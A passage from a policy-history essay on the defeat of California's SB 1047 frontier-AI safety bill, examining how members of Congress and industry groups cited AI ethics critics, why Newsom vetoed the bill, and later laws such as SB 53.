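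On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They repeated the complaint about neglected harms, but now said the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", as quoted by Roll Call. "Extreme misuse scenarios" describes SB 1047 much more accurately than "hypothetical existential risks". The eight may have added the reference to misuse in response to Wiener, who had written four days earlier, though they kept the word "existential", which he had objected to.

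Some observers thought the eight members of Congress had taken their arguments from industry. A San Francisco Chronicle reporter wrote that their warnings about economic harm appeared to echo Meta and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, in a report that GovTech republished as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, made the same accusation in *Setting the Record Straight* and called the choice between short-term and long-term risks a false dichotomy. Gandhi agreed with the members that deepfakes needed legislation and said Encode Justice was working on it.

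The evidence for this accusation is also only similar wording. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August, five days before Lofgren did, and both letters cite the same article in The Verge about Meta withholding a model from Europe. But the article was only a few weeks old and obviously useful to anyone arguing that regulation leads companies to withhold products. Andreessen Horowitz did not complain that the bill neglected present harms, so Lofgren did not get that argument from its letter.

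### Bender's testimony and the letter of 19 August

By the time Lofgren wrote again, Wiener had accepted several amendments, some of them suggested by Anthropic. GovTech reported that the amendments removed a planned new agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited when the state could sue a developer before any harm had occurred. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that they welcomed the changes but still thought the evidence too weak for such a restrictive law. To prevent attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, they recommended federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They cited AI ethics critics by name in their footnotes.

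A footnote in one letter cites an October 2023 hearing at which, according to the letter, Emily Bender gave testimony that "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". This is the clearest documented use of an AI ethics critic's work against the bill.

In the *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), given to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee, Bender called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and asked lawmakers to talk about automation instead. She explained that ChatGPT's only task is to produce a likely next word. People supply the meaning themselves, she said, much as they learn to ask a Magic 8 Ball toy only questions that fit its stock replies, and if they forget their own part in this, they can end up fearing fantasies. She described existential risk as the idea that an AI might become sentient and turn on people, and called discussion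 of such machines "a deflection and a distraction" because it located the danger in the technology instead of in people's choices and distracted from harms that were already occurring.

With SB 1047, Wiener wanted developers to test whether people could use a model to build weapons or attack infrastructure, and the bill did not rest on the assumption that AI would become sentient. Bender did not discuss weapons or attacks on infrastructure in her testimony. She could not have been responding to the bill's text, because Wiener introduced the full bill about four months after the hearing. He had, however, published an outline in September 2023.

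The best support for Lofgren and Eshoo's reading is Bender's account of how language models work. Someone who accepts that ChatGPT merely produces plausible text may doubt that a successor could help anyone design a pathogen. Bender did not draw that conclusion, and it does not follow, since plausible text can include correct instructions. Still, the tone of her testimony could reasonably leave a reader thinking that tests for dangerous capabilities were pointless.

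Lofgren and Eshoo did not mention the regulation that Bender had asked for. She wanted companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine's output or when automation has influenced a decision about them, and to disclose what data they train systems on and how well the systems perform. She also wanted some recourse for people harmed by automated systems, and research money for the humanities and social sciences. Finally, she wanted rules that always make clear which person or organisation is accountable for harm caused by a system's output. She did not say that this must be the developer, but her demand is still in tension with opposing a bill that would have held developers liable for catastrophic harm, especially as Lofgren had objected to that liability twelve days earlier.

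Lofgren and Eshoo cited Raji and Dobbe's 2020 workshop paper to show that AI safety researchers disagree about scope, taxonomies and definitions. The paper re-examines three problems from a well-known 2016 list of AI safety problems, whose first author, Dario Amodei, later became the head of Anthropic. For each problem, Raji and Dobbe looked at real failures. In one, an experimental Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In another, a Texas cancer centre invested $62 million in an IBM system that doctors never came to trust, partly because it relied on guidelines and published studies instead of patient records.

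Raji and Dobbe criticise the field's vocabulary, as Lofgren and Eshoo said. They also argue that speculative models of danger have limits and that researchers must check them against real cases, which fits the letter's demand for evidence. But they do not advise legislators to wait until the field agrees on its terms. The Uber case is evidence against waiting, because the company already had a safety procedure but lacked a reason to follow it. They also doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise over customers' privacy if the law had not protected video records. A legislator could take these cases as an argument for imposing legal duties on developers.

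Raji is one of the AI ethics critics. Dobbe is harder to classify because he calls his subject safety. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), he describes research on safety, sustainability and justice that has informed environmental assessments in the EU's AI Act and an algorithm watchdog in the Netherlands. He does not oppose regulation, and he is closer to the ethics critics than to technical researchers who study models in isolation.

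In another footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo gave an example of the disagreement among researchers. They wrote that a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", and cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by the technical researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. The footnote conflates two claims. The phrase about sparks comes from a study of GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, while the 2023 paper was responding to the idea of emergence put forward in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022).

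Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example in which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on the same benchmark. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a model must get ten digits right to solve a problem, and gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it solves the problem with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the chance of a complete solution rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Researchers who count only complete solutions therefore see a sudden leap, even though the share of correct digits improves steadily.

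The abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), says that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". "Debunked" is too strong for this. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence*, the result holds for some of the abilities Wei and colleagues listed, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. More importantly, the dispute is about whether abilities arrive suddenly, and both sides accept that larger models have them. A model that solves 90% of the problems can do so however its ability developed. If abilities grow smoothly with scale, regulators can predict them better, which strengthens the case for requiring tests of the largest models.

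Lofgren and Eshoo supported the claim that openness makes AI safer and more transparent by citing a joint statement that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published in October 2023. The statement was advocacy rather than a research finding. Mozilla also opposed SB 1047 because it feared the bill would shut out people who build on open models. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that Mozilla was "not against there being AI regulation, just the opposite".

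Lofgren and Eshoo also warned of regulatory capture in their letter, replying to supporters' frequent claim that only a few large firms would have to comply with SB 1047. They said those firms could then influence the regulators to protect their own power. To support their warning that the bill would entrench large companies, they cited a *Nature* article about keeping control of medical AI away from big technology firms.

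### Whom industry cited

Within days, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, reprinted Lofgren's sentence about "hypothetical existential risks" and her whole list of neglected harms in an article on the opposition. No other industry document discussed here repeats the distraction claim so directly.

In the same article, CalChamber quoted at length from a commentary in Fortune by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who warned that the bill would damage open-source development and university research. It also quoted a statement by researchers and students, most of them from University of California campuses, who called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". These were technical researchers who opposed SB 1047 itself. Other scientists of equal standing supported it. On the same day as Lofgren's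 first letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Because CalChamber could quote researchers who shared its opposition, it had little need to cite an ethics scholar who had never mentioned the bill.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, asked for a veto on 22 August in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It wrote that it shared many of Lofgren and Khanna's concerns about the bill's "vast scope", and cited Lofgren's letter of 7 August. The citation is odd because Lofgren had complained in that letter that the bill left out discrimination, misinformation and other harms, a complaint the Chamber omitted. In its other footnotes, the Chamber cited Khanna's press release, a McKinsey report, a Forbes article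 and two of its own documents.

Five days later, eight organisations sent Newsom a joint letter, which NetChoice (2024) published and the R Street Institute also published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The signatories included NetChoice, a trade association; R Street, a free-market think tank; Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group; and TechFreedom, another think tank. The joint letter quoted the eight Democrats' letter, which said it would be unreasonable to expect developers to control what users do. A day later, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) presented the joint letter as following growing opposition from California's members of Congress.

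The coalition also called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". As proof it quoted a summary of a study of language models on the website ScienceDaily. According to the quotation, such models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, so they "pose no existential threat to humanity". But that passage of the letter is about people using AI to make weapons that cause mass casualties. A model that already contains useful knowledge could help a terrorist even if it cannot learn more on its own. The coalition answered a warning about catastrophe with a quotation about extinction, a confusion Wiener had objected to two weeks earlier. The study was technical research, and the letter's footnotes cite no AI ethics critics.

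The coalition also wrote that academics from leading universities opposed the bill. In a footnote, it cited an analysis by Context Fund, one of the eight organisations that signed the letter.

The remaining industry documents follow the same pattern:

- The 42 footnotes in the letter from Andreessen Horowitz lead mostly to statutes, court decisions, news articles and figures on the growth of computing power. The firm argued that the bill was vague, burdened start-ups and unlawfully interfered with commerce between states.
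- In a statement issued after the bill had passed both chambers, CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, named the eight Democrats and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.
- SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), which the Consumer Technology Association also signed, links to the letter of the eight and to a newsletter whose author compared the bill to a punishment for an industry already found guilty.
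- A letter of 6 September from CalChamber (2024) and 13 other organisations contains a reference to "speculative" weapons risks, without a source, and a quotation from Pelosi, who thought the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed".
- The National Venture Capital Association, NVCA (2024), cited nobody in its letter of 12 September.

None of these industry documents, from Andreessen Horowitz's letter in early August to NVCA's in September, cites an AI ethics critic or the 19 August letter in which Lofgren and Eshoo used Bender's testimony. When industry groups referred to a letter from Congress, they cited the one from 7 August or 15 August. The 7 August letter does cite Kapoor and colleagues, so a reader who followed CalChamber's or the U.S. Chamber's reference to Lofgren's letter would have found work by critics of AI hype cited there.

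This result is evidence against the idea that industry borrowed the critics' authority, but weaker evidence against the idea that it borrowed their arguments. Words such as "theoretical" and "speculative" could have come from the critics, from Lofgren, or from the lobbyists themselves. Google also opposed the bill, according to Roll Call, and the letters don't show whom company lobbyists cited to legislators in private. Still, letters to a Democratic governor were a natural place to quote a professor known for work on discrimination, and these groups quoted Democratic politicians instead. A governor has more reason to worry about opposition from Pelosi and eight members of his own party's delegation than about an academic's criticism.

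### From use to influence

The footnotes show that the letters used the critiques, but not that the critiques had any influence. Lofgren had already made her whole case on 7 August, and Bender's name appeared only twelve days later. Removing the footnote that cited Bender would not have changed Lofgren's position or any of the industry letters.

Bender could have influenced Lofgren ten months earlier, when she testified to subcommittees of the committee on which Lofgren led the Democrats. Several harms on Lofgren's list also appear in that testimony. But Lofgren and Eshoo mention 15 hearings since 2019 in which the risks of AI were a major subject, and say they reached their conclusion in no small part by consulting the committee's expert staff, who regularly talk to academics, companies and government agencies. Bender was one witness among many, and she may have confirmed an opinion the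 staff already held.

Lofgren also opposed the bill without opposing AI regulation in general. She told Wiener that she firmly supported AI governance against demonstrable risks. She liked the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing power, and after the amendments she and Eshoo also praised its public reporting requirements. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she thanked Newsom for vetoing the bill on 29 September but said that Congress should act. She and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal pre-emption, but they thought the state should leave the subject of SB 1047 to Congress.

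Lofgren was in much the same position as the critics she cited. She wanted rules on present harms and argued that a bill about catastrophe was the wrong place to start, but business groups used her letter and left out her demand for other rules. CalChamber had reprinted her list of neglected harms in full. It later added five "Costly Anti-AI Bills" to its annual assessment of legislation, all of them proposals to regulate businesses' use of AI.

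## What decided the fate of SB 1047

Some opponents of SB 1047 used the work of AI ethics critics, but the bill might have failed anyway. One way to check is to compare the record with the evidence each possible cause of its defeat would have produced. If the distraction claim was decisive, legislators should have abandoned the bill after Lofgren made that claim in August, or Newsom should have vetoed it for neglecting present harms. If industry's arguments were decisive, his reasons should match what companies and trade groups had already written. If money was decisive, he should also have sided with donors on bills unrelated to catastrophe. But the same evidence can fit more than one cause. A governor who says he wants to protect innovation may have found the argument convincing, or may owe a favour to the person who made it.

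### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. By early July it had received only two votes against, according to the voting record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Three Senate committees approved it unanimously, the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, and two Assembly committees approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1.

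Industry had made its case against SB 1047 well before any member of Congress wrote to Wiener. In an April letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" before training a model, including harm from versions modified by others. In June, a coalition warned in a letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier and have a "chilling effect" on research in California.

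Opposition in the legislature grew in August. The Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill by 11 to 3 on 15 August, the full Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. Lofgren's first letter, sent on 7 August, may have turned some legislators against the bill, but the timing fits the industry campaign equally well, and either way the Assembly still passed the bill by three to one.

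Lofgren and Eshoo's letter, which cited Bender's testimony, did not persuade Robert Rivas, the Assembly's speaker. He voted for the bill nine days after they sent him the letter.

The bill's opponents could lose in the legislature and still defeat the bill. In Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that industry was counting on a veto. California's legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979, so the bill's fate depended on what influenced Governor Newsom's decision.

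### How the bill grew weaker

Wiener published ten amended versions between March and late August. Several changes addressed criticism of particular clauses. In June, for example, he limited the duty to shut down copies of a model to copies the developer still controlled. He also added the cost of training to the definition of a covered model, because computing power gets cheaper and a threshold based on computing alone would eventually have applied to smaller firms.

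The standard of care is the part of the bill that academics are most likely to have changed. Earlier versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause catastrophic harm. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), opponents often claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee the safety of every possible use. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who opposed the bill called that "virtually impossible". They were right that nobody can give such a guarantee, but the bill did not require one, and it stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" in the final amendments, and according to Brookings, the misreading probably contributed to the change.

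That is an informed guess, since Brookings quotes nobody who made the change. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had spread the same misreading. Anthropic had also offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and it got most of what it asked for. The Caltech researchers may have mattered less than either company. The new standard, reasonable care, was only a partial loss for the bill's supporters. Brookings expected it to be less rigorous about safety but to make the law's requirements more certain, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years.

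This dispute was about what a developer can promise about a model and had nothing to do with neglected present harms. The professors involved could make their point without the AI ethics critics.

The same is true of Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whose commentary CalChamber had quoted. Her authority is easier to trace through the record than any ethics scholar's. She wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source developers, although Wiener had already narrowed it. Brookings found the remaining wording ambiguous, so her reading was defensible until the final amendments resolved the ambiguity. According to an account quoted on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li prominently, and neither mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her start-up. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one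 of three experts who would help him develop new rules.

### What Newsom wrote

Most of the reasons Newsom (2024) gave in his veto message of 29 September also appear in the veto request that the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies had sent him three weeks earlier.

| Newsom's reason | What opponents had argued | Closest view among AI ethics critics |
|---|---|---|
| Rules should depend on a system's actual risks, not on its cost or computing power | The bill equates size with risk (California Chamber of Commerce) | Thresholds exempt products already on sale (Myers West) |
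| The public may feel falsely secure, because small models can be as dangerous as large ones | Cheaper models could cause critical harms "unchecked" (California Chamber of Commerce) | No close match |
| The bill ignores whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data | The state should regulate uses, not the technology itself (California Chamber of Commerce) | A general preference for rules on uses |
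| Regulation must rest on empirical evidence | There is little evidence of mass-casualty harm (Lofgren) | Researchers should check speculative dangers against real failures (Raji and Dobbe) |
| California leads the industry, with 32 of the 50 top AI companies | California has 35 of the 50 and could lose its lead (California Chamber of Commerce) | No close match |

Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone sincerely holds the view about small models, since opponents had spent months demanding that the bill spare small developers. But the business groups had used this argument, calling the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", even though they were not asking for a broader bill. Newsom could have reached the view independently, but industry is its most likely source.

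Newsom's complaint about high-risk uses comes closest to the AI ethics critics' preference for rules on uses. But business groups and legislators elsewhere had asked for the same thing. Colorado had passed a law in May 2024 on AI that makes important decisions about people, and the law firm Covington & Burling noted that Newsom's approach resembled that law's. The idea could have come from any of these three sources, so his complaint is poor evidence that any one of them influenced him.

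A rule on uses is also weak protection against the danger that SB 1047 addressed. Astral Codex Ten imagines Meta releasing a model that al-Qaeda then adapts for terrorism. Such a rule would leave the responsibility with al-Qaeda, which is unlikely to comply.

Newsom's use of the word "demonstrable" is the best evidence that the distraction claim reached him. In the letter of 7 August published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with "demonstrable AI risks". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that on 17 September he told a conference audience he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. The wording is so similar that he or his staff may well have taken it from her. The eight House Democrats had also complained to him directly about "hypothetical" risks.

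In the veto message, however, Newsom used "demonstrable" differently. Lofgren had applied it to harms such as discrimination and misinformation, while Newsom wrote of "demonstrable risks to public safety" and praised federal work on national security, which is much closer to the subject of SB 1047. He also rejected the idea that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. On the same day he signed SB 896, which requires a state agency to assess threats from AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. His message and the signing suggest that he had not come to regard catastrophic risk as hype.

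Newsom mentioned present harms when he listed misinformation, deepfakes, online privacy and workplace disruption among the subjects of AI bills the legislature had sent him that year. But he cited those bills to show he was willing to regulate, and never wrote that SB 1047 had taken attention away from them.

### Money, open models and ambition

Newsom had close ties to people who wanted a veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Google's founders attended his wedding and that Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, is godfather to his eldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. One was the investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the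 billionaires* reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist.

His other decisions partly fit this explanation. He twice vetoed bills that would have required human operators in large driverless trucks. He also helped arrange a deal for Google and the state to fund journalism and AI research, in place of a bill that could have cost the technology companies much more. But he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for minors over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which also opposed SB 1047. SB 1047 also had famous and wealthy supporters, including Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Money probably gave opponents better access to Newsom, but they did not win every decision.

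Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, but that total covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047, so it doesn't measure their spending on the bill.

Access may have mattered more than spending. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) describes heavy lobbying by both sides in the month Newsom was deciding. Days before the veto, Newsom said the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was".

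Newsom's spoken remarks strongly support the view that concern for open models and start-ups influenced his veto. On 17 September he spoke of "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as quoted by Covington & Burling. The coalition letter of June had used the same phrase. He also said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." But the veto message doesn't mention open-source software, only a general worry about innovation. Either the final amendments had eased this concern, or he thought other reasons would look better in writing.

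Many opponents wanted the federal government to make the rules. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter of national security for Washington, and the business groups and Lofgren agreed. Newsom disagreed, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He acted on this view a year later, which suggests he wasn't just trying to avoid looking weak.

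Newsom's ambitions are harder to assess because they would leave little evidence. KQED reported speculation that, as a possible presidential candidate, he might not want to make enemies in a rich industry. But Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten, so ambition could also have been a reason to sign it. Thad Kousser, a political scientist quoted by KQED, suggested more simply that Newsom could not predict what the bill would do, heard many people in industry call it dangerous, and took what looked like the safer course.

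### Whether the critics were needed

Newsom would very probably have vetoed the bill even if no AI ethics critic had called existential risk a distraction. He was already hesitating before congressional Democrats got involved. In May he said of the bill that lawmakers had to balance the demand for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, KQED reported, and at a Berkeley event he warned against chasing "a shiny object", according to the business groups. By the time the Democrats wrote, he had the economic argument, and trade groups had supplied the rest of the case against the bill without citing any ethics scholars.

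His remark about the last person on the call is the best reason for doubt. If the decision was that close, something minor could have tipped it, including a phrase of Lofgren's. But the critics deserve credit or blame only if Lofgren got her argument from them and Newsom vetoed the bill because of it. She could have got it from them, since Bender had testified before her committee's subcommittees, but a veto on those grounds is hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto message, in which he accepted that catastrophic risks needed regulation. Lofgren and her colleagues may have mattered mainly because, as fellow Democrats, they gave him political cover for siding with industry.

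### The bill on discrimination

Opponents of SB 1047 who sincerely wanted California to deal with present harms first had plenty of chances to help. Newsom signed five of the nine bills on the list Wiener had sent to Lofgren, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024). The five covered election deepfakes, political advertisements, replicas of dead performers and tools for detecting AI-generated content. Two others, on sexual deepfakes and child pornography, are missing from the announcement, but he signed other bills on the same subjects. The remaining two never reached him.

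Another bill, AB 3211, would have required labels on AI-generated content, but the Senate did not take it up. Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, so even companies that disliked SB 1047 did not oppose every rule.

AB 2930 is a better test because it would have imposed costly duties on many businesses. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill would have regulated automated tools that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), developers and users would have had to assess each tool for discrimination before its first use and every year afterwards. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, they could not have sold or used the tool until they had reduced that risk. People would have had a right to know that a tool was being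 used to judge them, to get an explanation of the result and to correct wrong data. Discrimination could have cost $25,000 per violation.

AB 2930 would have regulated uses of AI, and it addressed one of the harms that Lofgren accused SB 1047 of neglecting. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, KQED reported, and nearly 100 companies opposed it, including the drug maker Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. On 15 August, the same day that eight House Democrats asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, the Senate's appropriations committee narrowed AB 2930 to employment. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the bill had until then also covered housing, education, health care, finance, criminal justice and several other fields. Bauer-Kahan then dropped the bill, partly because state agencies were already drafting rules on employment. Bloomberg Law's *AI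 Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that this happened about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on 31 August.

Opposing AB 2930 was not proof of bad faith, since the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, opposed it too. Google's objection was also reasonable on its face. The company argued that anything illegal without AI is already illegal with AI, and that the bill defined discrimination more broadly than existing civil rights law. Legislators replaced "unjustified" with "unlawful" in response to such complaints. The Consumer Technology Association said that the bill covered tools regardless of their risk and that rules should focus on the riskiest uses.

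The trade group TechNet is harder to excuse. It signed the September 2024 letter that criticised SB 1047 for regulating technology "instead of the implementation and uses of it". In 2025 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018, a successor to AB 2930 that also regulated uses. A coalition letter published by TechNet (2025) called the bill a "de-facto restraint on technology under the guise of an impact assessment bill" and demanded an exemption for businesses with 100 or fewer employees. Bauer-Kahan held the bill back that September. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the industry's concerns, and CalMatters (2025) lists large technology companies and venture capital firms among the bill's opponents.

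KQED also reported that European Union officials had singled out SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211 as the most important Californian bills. One official, Gerard de Graaf, thought the three together would achieve most of the aims of the EU's AI Act. All three failed within about a month. If critics of existential-risk framing had persuaded the industry to put present harms first, AB 2930 should have done better than SB 1047, but it never reached the governor, as SB 1047 did. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that co-sponsored SB 1047, also supported AB 2930, so the two bills were not simply competing for the same supporters.

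### What California did next

The experts whom Newsom appointed on the day of the veto published their final report on 17 June 2025. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The experts endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" policy. They also wrote that, since their March draft, evidence had grown that AI contributes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks and to concerns about loss of control.

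Senator Scott Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. According to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the largest AI companies must publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and employees who reveal serious dangers get legal protection. Companies can face penalties for breaking these rules, but the law creates no new liability for harm their systems cause. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as the product of the report he had commissioned. It took effect in January 2026.

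SB 53 helps show which of Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 mattered. Like SB 1047, it applies only to the largest developers and addresses catastrophe, not biased hiring or sensitive data. Because Newsom signed it, neither his objection to covering only the largest developers nor his complaint about high-risk uses, the one closest to the critics' position, appears to have been enough to cause the veto. The two clearest differences are that SB 53 dropped the liability that industry had fought and that Newsom now had a report from experts he had chosen. His demand for evidence may therefore have been sincere.

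The distraction claim returned, at least as a question, when an interviewer asked in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* why SB 53 concentrated on the worst imaginable harms. Wiener answered much as he had answered Lofgren, saying that the bill "was never intended to cover the field". If anyone raised the objection with Newsom, it did not stop the bill this time.

New York and Illinois went further. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported. Both states enacted these laws, but whether lobbyists used the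 distraction claim against them is an open question.

California's legislature kept working on both kinds of danger. In the final hours of its 2026 session, it passed two bills to set up voluntary outside reviews of AI models, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The session's other AI measures included McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act, which would bar employers from relying solely on an AI system to decide to fire or discipline someone.

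## Where the critics stood when limits were proposed

The AI ethics critics could have hurt SB 1047 even if nobody had quoted them, by dividing its supporters or withholding their own support. The best evidence of what they did is in signatures, testimony and campaigns. That record begins before SB 1047, with the pause letter of March 2023.

### Two documents in two weeks

Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major answered the pause letter on 31 March 2023 in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They traced the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and companies that deploy it, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought "fearmongering and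 AI hype" overshadowed them. They also wanted companies that build generative systems to answer for what those systems produce.

The four were not defending the pace of development. They described the race to build ever larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which nobody was obliged to accept. That description would have given little support to an investor who wanted fewer rules.

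Their colleagues had other objections. Mitchell had co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru and now worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. She complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Myers West made the usual distraction claim, that the letter drew attention from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

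Kapoor and Narayanan went further and opposed the pause itself. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, they wrote that the letter "plays right into the hands of the companies it seeks to regulate", because it exaggerated what the models could do and would encourage developers to keep them closed. They doubted that anyone could contain the technology, since a GPT-3-class model already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for search, personal assistants and medicine.

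An opponent of frontier limits could use almost all of that. But the laptop example is weaker than it seems, because the letter asked for a halt to models more powerful than GPT-4, which only a few companies could afford to train.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, also publicly opposed the pause that April. LeCun and Ng wanted research to continue, whereas Bender and Gebru objected to the priorities of those calling for the pause. No government had proposed a law requiring the pause, so neither group could have defeated one.

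Two weeks after the DAIR statement, Gebru and Myers West asked the European Union to put binding duties on the developers of large models. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act placed most duties on systems with a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications. General-purpose models can be adapted to many tasks and have no particular use when they are released, so the draft effectively exempted their developers. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and five colleagues (2023) asked the EU to end that exemption. Seven of the eight worked at DAIR, AI Now, the Mozilla Foundation, Hugging Face and Yale, and the other was an independent researcher. More than 50 people and organisations signed in support.

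They argued that if a model has absorbed slurs or private medical records from its training data, any product built on it may reproduce them, and the firm selling the product usually cannot inspect or repair the model. A law that covers only the product would therefore leave the harm in place and let the developer profit from it. They also criticized a clause in the member states' version of the law that would let a developer escape its duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions. They compared such exclusions to privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone.

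Gebru and colleagues warned that researchers had no settled way to evaluate such models. They concluded that models must be rigorously scrutinized before release and that the law should not accept a few narrow tests as enough. Lofgren later drew nearly the opposite conclusion, citing the immaturity of testing as a reason not to pass SB 1047.

These duties differ somewhat from limits on frontier models. The category included statistical models that predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits, and the listed harms were hate speech, discrimination and lost privacy, with no mention of weapons. But the duties would have applied to developers before release, however the model was later used. Gebru and colleagues rejected the same approach that the California Chamber of Commerce recommended, which was to regulate uses instead of the technology.

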